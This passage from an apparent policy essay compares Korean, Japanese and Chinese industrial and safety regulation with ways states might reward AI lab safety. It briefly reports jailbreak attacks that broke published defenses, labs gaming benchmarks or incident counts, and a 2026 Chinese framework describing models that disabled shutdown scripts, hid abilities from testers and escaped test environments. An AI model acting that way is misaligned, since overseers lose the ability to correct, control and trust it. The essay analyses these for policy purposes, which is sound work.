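The evidence that the quality of officials mattered is stronger. South Korea ran export promotion offices in 87 countries and moved managers between them. Barteska and Lee, in *Personnel is policy (implementation)*, used these moves to compare managers. The offices raised exports by 38 percent on average, and a manager one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six) raised them by a further 37 percent. A manager equally far below average therefore barely raised exports.

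### Debt, favorites and firms too large to fail

South Korea's foreign debt grew from $4.3 billion to $20.5 billion during the drive. Its economy grew about as fast, so the debt was 34 percent of national output in 1972 and 32 percent in 1979. But the state had guaranteed the loans, so the public would have paid if the firms had failed.

Korean savers had already paid for one corporate rescue. In August 1972 an emergency decree canceled companies' contracts with unofficial lenders and capped interest on the debts at 8 percent. According to Choi and Levchenko, the debts firms reported equaled 30.1 percent of all domestic credit.

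The government also favored its political allies. The Ssangyong group, owned by an elder of the ruling party, got nearly half of the country's cement-making capacity, although a rival had more experience. Amsden writes that no business could grow large without supporting the government financially. She argues that the favored groups still had to produce and export efficiently, and her case studies of about 35 companies mostly support this.

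When the state punished a failing company, it usually gave the factories to another conglomerate, which then grew larger. Daewoo took over an electronics maker, a construction firm and Shinjin's car business. In 1999 Daewoo collapsed with debts of more than $70 billion. The larger a firm is, the less believable the threat to cut off its support. Park's officials partly avoided this problem by keeping at least two firms in most industries, so they could move support from one to the other. A government that backed a single national AI lab could not do this.

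### Why exports were hard to fake

Foreign customers did much of the checking for Korean officials. A buyer in Chicago had no reason to pay for a bad shirt to help a Korean firm meet its target, so officials could judge a textile company without knowing anything about textiles. Only one of the 155 survey answers for 1976 mentioned a decline in quality.

Export figures could still be misleading. About 15 percent of the answers described price cutting or unprofitable sales, so some firms were meeting their targets by selling at a loss. Firms could also commit fraud, as some Turkish companies did in the 1980s by collecting export subsidies on shipments they had overpriced or invented.

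AI labs already face a similar test of their models' capabilities, because customers leave if a chatbot writes bad code. But few customers would notice that the same chatbot could help a stranger make a biological weapon. If that happened, most of the victims would not be customers. A state that wants to reward safety therefore has to find someone other than customers to judge it.

### Rewarding one task and losing another

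The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this difficulty in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some of their tasks. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In an invented example, an AI lab has ten research teams, with *a* of them working on capability and *s* on safety, so a + s = 10. Before any government reward, the lab expects to gain 20a − a² from capability work and 12s − s² from safety work, in millions of dollars. Because of the squared terms, each extra team adds less than the one before. The lab does best with seven capability teams, which earn it $91 million, and three safety teams, which earn it $27 million.

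Now the government offers $4 million for each capability team, whose work it can see in test scores. Keeping seven teams on capability would bring the lab $118 million plus $28 million, or $146 million. Moving one team over from safety brings $116 million plus $32 million, or $148 million, so the lab moves it. Larger rewards move more teams:

| Reward for each capability team | Capability teams | Safety teams |
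|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7 | 3 |
| $4 million | 8 | 2 |
| $8 million | 9 | 1 |
| $12 million | 10 | 0 |

The government got less safety work because it paid for something else that used the same people, even though it never asked for less. Holmström and Milgrom showed that in such cases the best reward for the measurable task may be small or even zero.

If the government also paid $4 million for each safety team, the lab would go back to seven and three. Or the government could support only labs with at least three safety teams, which would work at any level of reward. In both cases, officials would have to be able to tell real safety teams from renamed capability teams.

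The example assumes a fixed number of teams. A lab that used the money to hire more people might not have to cut its safety work. Some work also serves both purposes, since making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer as well as more useful. The problem is worst when staff or computing power is scarce and the safety work has no commercial value.

Korean export policy had a version of this problem. In the 1976 survey, 18 percent of the answers were that targets had diverted goods from the home market. Park's government accepted this because it cared much more about exports than about Korean shoppers. The managers of the export promotion offices had an easier job, since each worked on a single task with a measurable result. Barteska and Lee wrote on a World Bank blog that they chose to study the offices partly for this reason.

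### Could a state reward safety directly?

One possible target is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Officials could support only labs whose models refuse 99 percent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. But a lab could train its model on the list, or make it refuse anything similar, including a biologist's ordinary questions. Keeping the prompts secret and also testing the model on harmless requests would make both tactics harder.

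Even then, the score depends on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. They broke most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. A better target would be how long a skilled team needs to break the safeguards. If the state chose the team and paid it extra for every flaw it found, the team would have a reason to be strict, much as a foreign buyer did.

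Counting incidents is cheaper but much easier to game. Labs discover many incidents themselves, so a lab that loses support for a high count will gain by looking less carefully. A low count is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If five labs each went ten years without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as about 6 percent per lab per year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Officials would do better to reward prompt reporting and punish concealment. American aviation regulators similarly waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

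Audits can cover things that outsiders can't test through a chatbot, such as how well a lab protects its model files. Their usual weakness is that the auditor depends on the company or its industry. In 2014, for example, a shipowners' association cleared the overloaded ferry *Sewol* to sail. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

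An AI audit would be harder because there is no agreed unit for measuring a lab's safety culture, as there is for chimney smoke. A lab could write every document on a checklist and change nothing else. Still, the Gujarat result suggests that a state can make auditors much more honest by choosing and paying them itself.

None of these measures is as good as exports were. Tests by independent attackers probably come closest for misuse, and audits for security. Both would work better as a minimum standard for receiving support than as a way of ranking labs, because a lab that has to come first will look for every easy way to raise its score.

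### South Korea's contest for a national AI model

In June 2025 South Korea began a contest that looks a lot like the old export policy. The government would give computing power to several private teams, test their AI models in rounds and drop the weakest. The aim was a Korean model that performed at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

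In January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT dropped two of the five original teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud lost its place because it had used part of a Chinese model. The ministry then held an extra call for entrants, through which the startup Motif Technologies joined, according to *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다* (정, 2026). In August the ministry cut Motif and kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

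The support came in short stages, so the ministry could stop it easily. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that each team that survived the August round would get advanced chips that cost about 40 billion won (somewhat under $30 million) to rent for six months.

The second-round scoring had no separate category for safety. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, counted for 40 points, experts' judgments for 35 and users' judgments for 25. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis and 15 from a state agency's tests. The experts or the agency may have considered safety, but the announced weights did not show how many points a safer model would earn. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the contest rewarded capability and usefulness and left safety to another part of the government. South Korea deals with safety separately, in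 its AI Basic Act.

Even capability was hard to judge. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, well ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31, but Motif got the lowest total score in the evaluation. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry said Motif's model had done less well on usability. It would not publish each team's scores, in case people misread them or they harmed a company.

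Motif's result was possible because the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, while they were 5 points apart on users' judgments and 2.4 on experts'. Combining several measures may well have been sensible, because a lab can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. Some people had accused contestants of doing so, though Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it found no evidence of systematic memorization. But Motif had to trust a panel, whereas a Korean exporter that missed its target in 1970 could see the reason in its own sales figures.

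The ministry also kept changing the contest. Newsway's *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (2026) reported in August that the ministry had already revised the format and criteria several times and was reconsidering whether Korean companies should compete against each other at all. By late September it was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation, though the science minister said the project would continue. In October the ministry still expected to choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate 4.7 trillion won program for more advanced models would start the following month, according to Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

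That budget is about 39 times the cost of the chips for the August survivors. It could give the ministry much more influence over Korean labs, and the ministry could make a safety standard a condition of entry. But a lab will invest in meeting a condition only if it expects the condition to still apply at the next evaluation.

### Land and power for American data centers

The US government has had a similar opportunity, because labs need enormous data centers, which need land, electricity and permits. President Biden tied help with these needs to safety in an executive order of January 14, 2025. He told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build large AI data centers at their own expense. The companies would have to follow security guidelines and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there.

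President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before either department had chosen a developer, so nobody learned whether the conditions would have changed a lab's behavior. Trump's replacement order offered faster environmental reviews, federal land and financial support. Projects qualified mainly by size, for example if the sponsor had committed at least $500 million. The order set no conditions on how labs test or secure their models. On July 24, the Energy Department named four sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

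Biden's conditions might have had little effect anyway, because a lab that disliked them could build on private land, as OpenAI and its partners did in Abilene, Texas. Sanko Steamship avoided Japanese state direction in a similar way, by borrowing privately. Federal help would be worth more to a lab if it came with electricity that the lab could not get elsewhere.

The government's leverage also depends on the form of its support. A permit is a weak basis for safety conditions, because a court may strike down a condition unrelated to the law behind the permit. An air pollution permit, for example, probably couldn't require a lab to test its chatbot for jailbreaks. The government has more freedom to set terms when it leases land to a lab, but it would hesitate to evict a lab whose models federal agencies relied on. It could keep more leverage by releasing land and power in stages, each after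 an outside security audit. Korean officials had similar leverage when they renewed loans.

Congress has attached conditions to industrial support before. The CHIPS Act of 2022 barred companies that took its subsidies from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and let the government reclaim the money if they did. Officials can check that condition fairly easily because a chip factory is hard to hide. To check Biden's conditions, they would have needed people inside the data centers who understood the models.

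## When the agency that promotes an industry also oversees its safety

In Japan and South Korea, the officials or trade bodies that checked whether companies met the government's safety conditions were often also trying to help the industry grow. Japan's nuclear regulator let a power company put off safety work at the Fukushima Daiichi plant for years before a tsunami wrecked it in 2011. In 2014, South Korean inspectors cleared an overloaded ferry that capsized and killed 304 people. Yet in the 1960s and 1970s, Japanese cities with little legal power persuaded factories to emit less sulfur than the law allowed.

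### The nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry

MITI, the ministry behind Japan's administrative guidance, became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001. METI promoted nuclear power, and its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the reactors. NISA's officials answered to a minister whose energy policy depended on keeping reactors running. Many countries had started with a similar arrangement, but most had since separated promotion from regulation, according to the blog Nuke Power Talk (2011). After an earthquake caused a radiation leak at a Japanese plant in 2007, the International Atomic Energy Agency advised Japan to take NISA out of METI. The Japan Times' *Nuclear reform will be uphill slog* (2011) reports that the government ignored the advice.

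On March 11, 2011, a tsunami roughly 15 meters high hit Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for about 6 meters. The water cut power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate. In July 2012, the commission reported that the disaster was man-made, and it blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

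The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific order. Japan tightened its earthquake guidelines that same year, and NISA told companies to check their existing reactors against them. TEPCO's final report was due in June 2009, but the company quietly moved the date to January 2016. Both knew that the plant needed strengthening, but NISA left the work to TEPCO's discretion, and TEPCO had done none of it on the three reactors that later melted down.

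Regulators had also told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, and then asked the companies to write the justification. NISA never passed on measures that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for coping when a reactor's normal systems are destroyed. The commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident. It called the old regulators' independence "a mockery", and the Nuclear Regulation Authority, NISA's successor, quotes that passage in its account of its origins.

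NISA had noticed the problems, but TEPCO had little reason to expect punishment. That left p, the chance of being caught and punished, close to zero in the compliance condition, C < p × L. According to the commission, companies and regulators both worried that stricter rules would help people suing to close existing reactors. The prospect of a retirement job in the industry gave officials another reason to be lenient. In January 2011 the former head of METI's energy agency became an adviser to TEPCO, less than six months after leaving the ministry.

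A tougher regulator might still have failed to prevent the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe evacuees damages, because the tsunami was much larger than the one officials could have foreseen and would probably have flooded the plant even with a new seawall. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could also have made TEPCO waterproof the buildings. The ruling weakens the claim that NISA caused the disaster, but not the evidence that the agency let TEPCO miss deadlines.

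### The regulator that replaced it

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), run by five commissioners, opened on September 19, 2012, and took over safety work that several bodies had shared. It formally belongs to the Environment Ministry, but the minister can't tell the commissioners what to decide. Katsuta and Suzuki (2020), in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, consider this independence the most important part of the reform. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Towards enhanced nuclear safety in Japan*, a "no return rule" was meant to stop senior officials who came from METI from returning there. The law also let the NRA apply new standards to old reactors, so a company could no longer rely on a license from the 1970s.

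*Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020) found that the NRA had been robust in deciding which reactors could restart, though many people had expected little from the new agency. It differed most clearly from NISA in how it handled deadlines. In 2019 power companies said they would be late in building backup control centers that could withstand a terrorist attack, and the NRA refused to give them more time. Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at its Sendai plant in March 2020 because its center was not ready. In 2024 the NRA rejected a reactor under the new standards for the first time, refusing to let one at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

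Critics still object to several parts of the reform. CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, complained in early 2026 that the NRA takes staff on loan from companies it regulates and assigns them to its licensing department. A second inquiry, by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, reviewed Japan's progress ten years after the disaster and criticized "homework style" regulation. Under this approach, the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. The inquiry contrasted this with setting an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and making the company work out how to meet it. Another gap is that the NRA does not review evacuation plans before a reactor restarts.

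The reform is also easier to undo than it looks. The 2012 law required a review after three years and raised the possibility of moving the NRA to the Cabinet Office, closer to politicians. The agency's foreign advisers feared for its independence, according to The Japan Times' *Foreign advisers fear for loss of nuclear regulator's independence* (2015). The NRA stayed where it was, but in 2023 it gave up some of its authority. The government wanted to run reactors for more than 60 years, and the commissioners voted four to one for a plan that let METI decide how long a reactor may operate. The NRA can still close an aging reactor that fails its safety checks.

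### The Sewol and its inspectors

South Korea's ferry inspections were structured differently but had a similar weakness. After a ferry sinking killed more than 300 people in 1970, Park Chung-hee's government decided that someone should check passenger ships before they sailed. It did not want to pay for this, so a 1972 law gave the job to the Korea Shipping Association, which represented the shipowners. The association hired the safety managers, and its members paid for them. Another private body, the Korean Register, inspected the ships themselves.

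Retired officials ran both organizations. Ten of the 12 people who had chaired the association came from senior government posts, as did eight of the 12 former heads of the Register. A law restricted retired officials from joining the industries they had supervised, but it exempted bodies that did the government's work. Every inspection that a ministry delegated could therefore create jobs for its own staff after they retired.

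The ferry *Sewol* passed through four sets of checks:

- **The route.** Its owner, Chonghaejin, submitted false documents when it applied to add a second ship between Incheon and the island of Jeju. An official told reporters that the agency did not consider a company's past accidents in such cases, according to Carrier Management (2014).
- **The ship.** Chonghaejin added decks to carry more passengers, which made the *Sewol* less stable. The Korean Register approved the changes but lowered the cargo limit to 987 tons.
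- **The operating rules.** The Coast Guard's reviewers noticed that documents were missing and asked for them. The Coast Guard approved the rules without receiving them.
- **The departure.** The association's safety manager relied on the captain's report of 657 tons and 150 cars. The real load, including vehicles, was 2,142 tons. To hide the extra weight, the crew had pumped out more than half of the ballast water that kept the ship upright.

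The last check, for overloading, should have been easy because cargo weights were already being recorded. Yet an official at the association told the Associated Press that it was unable to judge whether a ship was overloaded (Claims Journal, 2014). India TV's *South Korea ferry was routinely overloaded* describes how one industry-connected body set the cargo limit and another recorded the cargo, with neither required to inform the other. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the *Sewol* was regularly overloaded.

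Safety managers who tried to be strict often got into trouble with their bosses at the association. They also could no longer stop a ship themselves and had to ask the Coast Guard to do it. Chonghaejin was the only ferry company on its route, which made officials reluctant to punish it. In 2011 some members of parliament proposed a bill to move the managers out of the association, but the government opposed it and it failed.

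Prosecutors arrested association officials, two of them for destroying documents, but found little evidence that shipowners had bribed inspectors. The inspectors' employers had an interest in letting ships sail, so no one needed to bribe inspectors to overlook violations. That conflict of interest was harder to fix than bribery would have been. Other critics blamed deregulation, because the government had raised the maximum age of ferries from 25 years to 30 in 2009. The change probably encouraged Chonghaejin to buy an 18-year-old ship, but an old ship with a proper load and full ballast would have been much less likely to capsize. After the disaster, the government moved the safety managers to a public body.

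### Yokohama's deal with a power plant

In the early 1960s Yokohama was filling in its coastline for industry, and nearby residents were petitioning against the smoke. The city had no legal authority over factory emissions. It studied residents' health and the winds around Negishi Bay, then used the results to bargain with companies that wanted to build there. In December 1964 it signed an agreement that held a coal-fired power plant to stricter limits than the law did, according to Yokohama City's *Environmental Conservation Agreement*. TEPCO signed a similar one the next year.

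Other cities copied the idea. City of Kawasaki's *From Industrial Pollution to Urban Living Pollution* reports that in 1970 Kawasaki made agreements with 39 factories that used 90 percent of the city's petroleum. Some agreements were very specific. In 1968 TEPCO, which wanted to build a plant at Oi in Tokyo, promised that from 1973 the plant would burn only Indonesian crude oil with 0.1 percent sulfur. In 1974 Kansai Electric agreed with Osaka Prefecture to limit its annual and daily sulfur oxide emissions, its annual nitrogen oxide emissions, its fuel use, and the sulfur content of its fuel. Matsuno and Ueta write in *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan* that companies kept to these agreements, though the law did not require them to sign.

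Companies had several reasons to sign. A new plant needed land and local cooperation, and a city could make both hard to get. Welch and Hibiki (2003) attributed the success of Kitakyushu's agreements to pressure from residents, weak existing laws, and the city's regulatory power and other resources. Voters were also electing mayors and governors who campaigned against pollution, such as Ichio Asukata in Yokohama and Ryokichi Minobe in Tokyo. Companies faced a growing risk of lawsuits too. Asthma patients in Yokkaichi sued six companies in 1967 and won in 1972.

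TEPCO also had a motive unrelated to clean air. *Political Economy of Low Sulfurization and Air Pollution Control Policy in Japan* (Terao 2013) shows that MITI kept the price of heavy fuel oil high to protect refiners. In 1960 power companies paid 7,480 yen per kiloliter for it, while refiners paid 5,600 yen for imported crude. Even after adjusting for heat content, heavy oil cost 27 percent more. TEPCO wanted to burn crude directly, but MITI first refused and then allowed only a high-sulfur variety. Promising Tokyo's government that it would burn cleaner crude gave TEPCO a respectable reason to escape the restriction, and TEPCO itself proposed the clause. So C was much lower than it appeared, and in some plants it may have been negative.

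### What cut the sulfur

Japan's sulfur emissions fell throughout the 1970s. By fiscal 1978, 93.8 percent of monitoring stations met the national air standard for sulfur, and by 1981 the figure was 98.9 percent. But the agreements were only part of the cause. In a single session at the end of 1970, the Diet passed six new pollution laws and strengthened eight others. The changes let prefectures set stricter limits than the national ones and made it a crime to exceed a limit. They also deleted a clause requiring officials to keep pollution control in harmony with economic growth. In 1971 the government created an Environment Agency outside MITI.

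The main national limit on sulfur, in force since 1968, had an odd flaw. It set the hourly emissions allowed from each chimney as

q = K × 10⁻³ × H²

where H is the effective height of the chimney in meters and K is a number that officials chose for each area. With K at 5, a 100-meter chimney could emit 50 cubic meters of sulfur oxides an hour, and a 200-meter chimney could emit 200. A company could therefore comply by building a taller chimney, which spread the pollution over a wider area without reducing it. The government kept lowering K until 1976, but it also needed a limit on whole plants. It introduced one in 1974 and had it fully in force only in May 1978, by which time most of the air already met the standard. The local agreements had limited fuel and total emissions years earlier.

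Studies disagree about how much Japan's pollution control agreements mattered. Matsuno (2007), in *Pollution control agreements in Japan*, reports that earlier case studies credited them with a larger role in cutting sulfur than any other policy. Two surveys by Matsuno also supported the view that the agreements controlled much of the traditional industrial pollution. Elliott and Okubo (2016), in *Ecological modernization in Japan*, tested whether companies invested more in pollution control in years when cities signed more agreements, and found weak or inconsistent effects. Their results were broadly similar when they used pollution levels instead of investment.

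Elliott and Okubo's test could easily have missed a real effect. It used only 21 years of national data and weighted every agreement equally, so Kansai Electric's deal with Osaka counted no more than one with a small workshop. It also measured spending on equipment, although Terao argues that most of the fall in sulfur came from switching fuels. The case studies could overstate the effect, because researchers tend to study famous successes such as Yokohama.

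Fuel prices, cheap government loans, a levy on sulfur that paid for victims' medical care and two oil crises also encouraged companies to cut sulfur emissions, so any exact estimate of each factor's effect would be guesswork. The agreements probably explain why large plants near big cities changed fuels as early as they did. National law probably mattered more in smaller towns, where mayors had less to bargain with. Refiners, afraid of losing the power companies as customers, invested heavily in removing sulfur from heavy oil, and small factories could then burn the cleaner oil in their old boilers.

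### Why TEPCO behaved so differently

TEPCO signed strict agreements on sulfur but stalled for years on earthquakes and tsunamis, so a careless company culture can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that cleaner fuel gave it more freedom to choose what it burned, whereas a seawall would only have cost money. Another is that TEPCO signed the Oi agreement when it wanted to build a new plant, but at Fukushima it already had its reactors, so a regulator that wanted changes would have had to threaten to close them.

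The overseer's independence mattered too, but separating promoters from regulators is not enough. An overseer needs to depend on people who suffer when safety fails. Yokohama had promoted industry by creating land for factories and inviting them in, yet its mayor could still bargain hard because he needed the votes of people who breathed the smoke. The Korea Shipping Association was formally separate from the government but had no independence from the shipowners.

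That is harder to arrange for AI. People who live next to a data center may object to its noise or water use, but they are no more likely than anyone else to suffer from a cyberattack that uses a model running there. A city bargaining over a data center would probably ask for less noise before it asked for better safeguards.

Sulfur was also easy to measure, and the World Bank Institute's *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance* (2005) names effective monitoring by local governments among the main reasons for Japan's success. City officials could inspect a plant, test its fuel and compare the results with the air outside. Towns near nuclear plants also had safety agreements, which *A Study on the Nuclear Safety Agreements* (Sugawara, Tanabe and Kimura, 2011) compares with the pollution agreements. But a town can't directly measure the chance of a rare tsunami, as it can sulfur in the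 air. The port had the *Sewol*'s cargo weights all along, which shows that measurement is of little use unless someone has the right to see the numbers and a reason to act on them.

### Does a separate regulator know enough?

People who want to keep safety officials close to the promoting ministry argue that a separate regulator will know less and have less influence. The engineers who best understand a reactor usually work for the company that runs it or the ministry that funds it. When Japan was designing the NRA, *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted* (Sawada, 2012) argued that the new agency's success would depend on its staff and their professional skills. Hideaki Shiroyama, a specialist in nuclear regulation at the University of Tokyo, similarly warned that independence alone was not enough, according to Eco-Business' *Japan's nuclear regulatory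 reform may be easier said than done*. The NRA faced this problem from the start because it had to rely on many officials who had worked at NISA.

The argument about knowledge supports paying regulators well, but it does little to justify the old system. NISA had ample access inside METI and knew about the tsunami risk, the missing reinforcements and the late report, but it lacked the will to make TEPCO act. A regulator can also bring in expertise, as the NRA did in 2014 when it absorbed a government body of several hundred nuclear safety specialists.

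The argument about influence is stronger. METI had a seat in the cabinet and could have forced TEPCO to spend money if it had wanted to. The NRA, by contrast, depends on a law that politicians can change, as they did with the age limit for reactors. Still, the NRA has closed a working reactor over a missed deadline, and NISA took no action that strong at Fukushima.

The shortage of experts is worse in AI, because labs can pay far more than governments and the technology changes faster than reactors do. A government may have to borrow staff from labs or put its testers in a department that also promotes the industry, as the United States did when it placed CAISI, its center for testing AI models, in the Commerce Department. If so, it could at least adopt the NRA's rule against going back and apply it to people on loan from companies as well as to senior officials. The rule would make recruiting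 harder, since few engineers would leave a lab for a year of government work if they could never return.

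## China: launch approval, required tests and political pressure

Unlike Japan's Cabinet Office, China's government can keep a chatbot off the market. Since August 2023, companies have needed clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before they offer generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to the Chinese public. The CAC's main job is to control what people read and post online, and most of its AI testing has the same purpose. Other officials have pressed companies less formally, by halting a share sale, taking board seats and restricting engineers' travel.

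### How Baidu's chatbot reached the public

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled its chatbot ERNIE Bot on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. At first only invited users could try it. In July the CAC and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI, which took effect on August 15. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on August 31, and three other Chinese developers, SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, opened theirs the same day. Four rival companies are unlikely to have finished on the same day by chance, so the shared date is good evidence that the government decided when these products launched.

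A chatbot like ERNIE goes through two procedures, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), which draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. The older one is the algorithm registry, which the government created in 2022 for software that recommends videos or news. A company reports what its service does, what type of algorithm it uses and how it assessed the risks. Registration is mostly a formality. Baidu made two entries for ERNIE, one for its consumer app and website and one for products it sells to businesses.

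The second procedure, the generative AI filing, is much harder. The company sends the CAC's provincial office a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts on the unreleased chatbot so they can question it themselves. If the officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model on examples of better ones, and the officials test it again. No company formally fails, but some may repeat this process for a long time.

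Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. The legal scholar Angela Zhang wrote that many firms only have to register, while Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote that officials withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. For a new public chatbot, Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better.

The filing usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that it had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. The older registry is much larger, with 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry*. Because officials publish only successful filings, outsiders can't tell how many models they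 have held back, or why.

In the compliance condition, C < p × L, the loss L is very large because a company that skips the filing risks losing the whole Chinese consumer market. The probability of detection, p, is close to 1 at launch, because anyone can see that a chatbot is available and officials have already used it. It drops after launch because updates are mostly invisible. ChinaTalk found that the registries list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share one entry. The system doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

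### What the test requires

The current test comes from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. It replaced a February 2024 technical document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and kept nearly all the same thresholds. The standard is nominally a recommendation, but the CAC uses it to judge filings, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting approval.

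| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
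| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

Companies write the questions themselves and have to update them at least once a month. They also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they update every week.

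The requirement in the last row of the table stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its question bank must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot has to talk about politics in a way that officials accept.

DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the organizations that drafted the standard. Their involvement gave officials the close ties to firms that Peter Evans thought a state needs, and it probably explains why companies can meet the standard's numerical requirements. It also let the companies help write the tests they have to pass. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese labs compete so fiercely.

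### What the test leaves out

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", nine under discrimination, five under commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven under other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The eight core-values risks include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography, so the test is not purely political. Many of the other risks would also appear on an American company's list. However, the 31 risks do not include a model helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or escaping human control. An examiner could treat instructions for growing a pathogen as a danger to national security, but the company is not required to ask its model for them.

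A question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 core-values and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 required questions, of which 400 (35 percent) concern core values. In a bank of 2,000, the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. For the questions a model should refuse, the rules require coverage of only the 17 core-values and discrimination risks.

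The 2024 document at least mentioned severe risks, telling companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard dropped that passage.

Adding biological weapons to the list would not be enough to fix the test. Suppose the CAC required 20 questions about them in a bank of 2,000. A model that answered all 20 fully and helpfully would lose about one percentage point, and could still easily reach the 90 percent needed to pass. A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable for merely offensive content, but a severe risk needs its own, much stricter limit. It also needs a different kind of test. Officials can judge a paragraph about Tiananmen Square by reading it, but to find out whether a model can break into a company's network, someone has to give it tools and a network to attack.

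Chinese officials do write about these dangers, mostly in guidance that carries no penalties. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through the AI Safety Governance Framework, produced under the CAC's direction. The first edition, in September 2024, said future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also covered the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

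TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on September 14, 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Earlier editions mostly described hypothetical future behavior, but this one describes reported cases in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The committee, TC260, also manages the national standard, so the people who would have to add such risks to the test know about them.

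In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and false answers as examples of what the benchmark would measure, and both are much more ordinary problems.

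### Pressure on the owners

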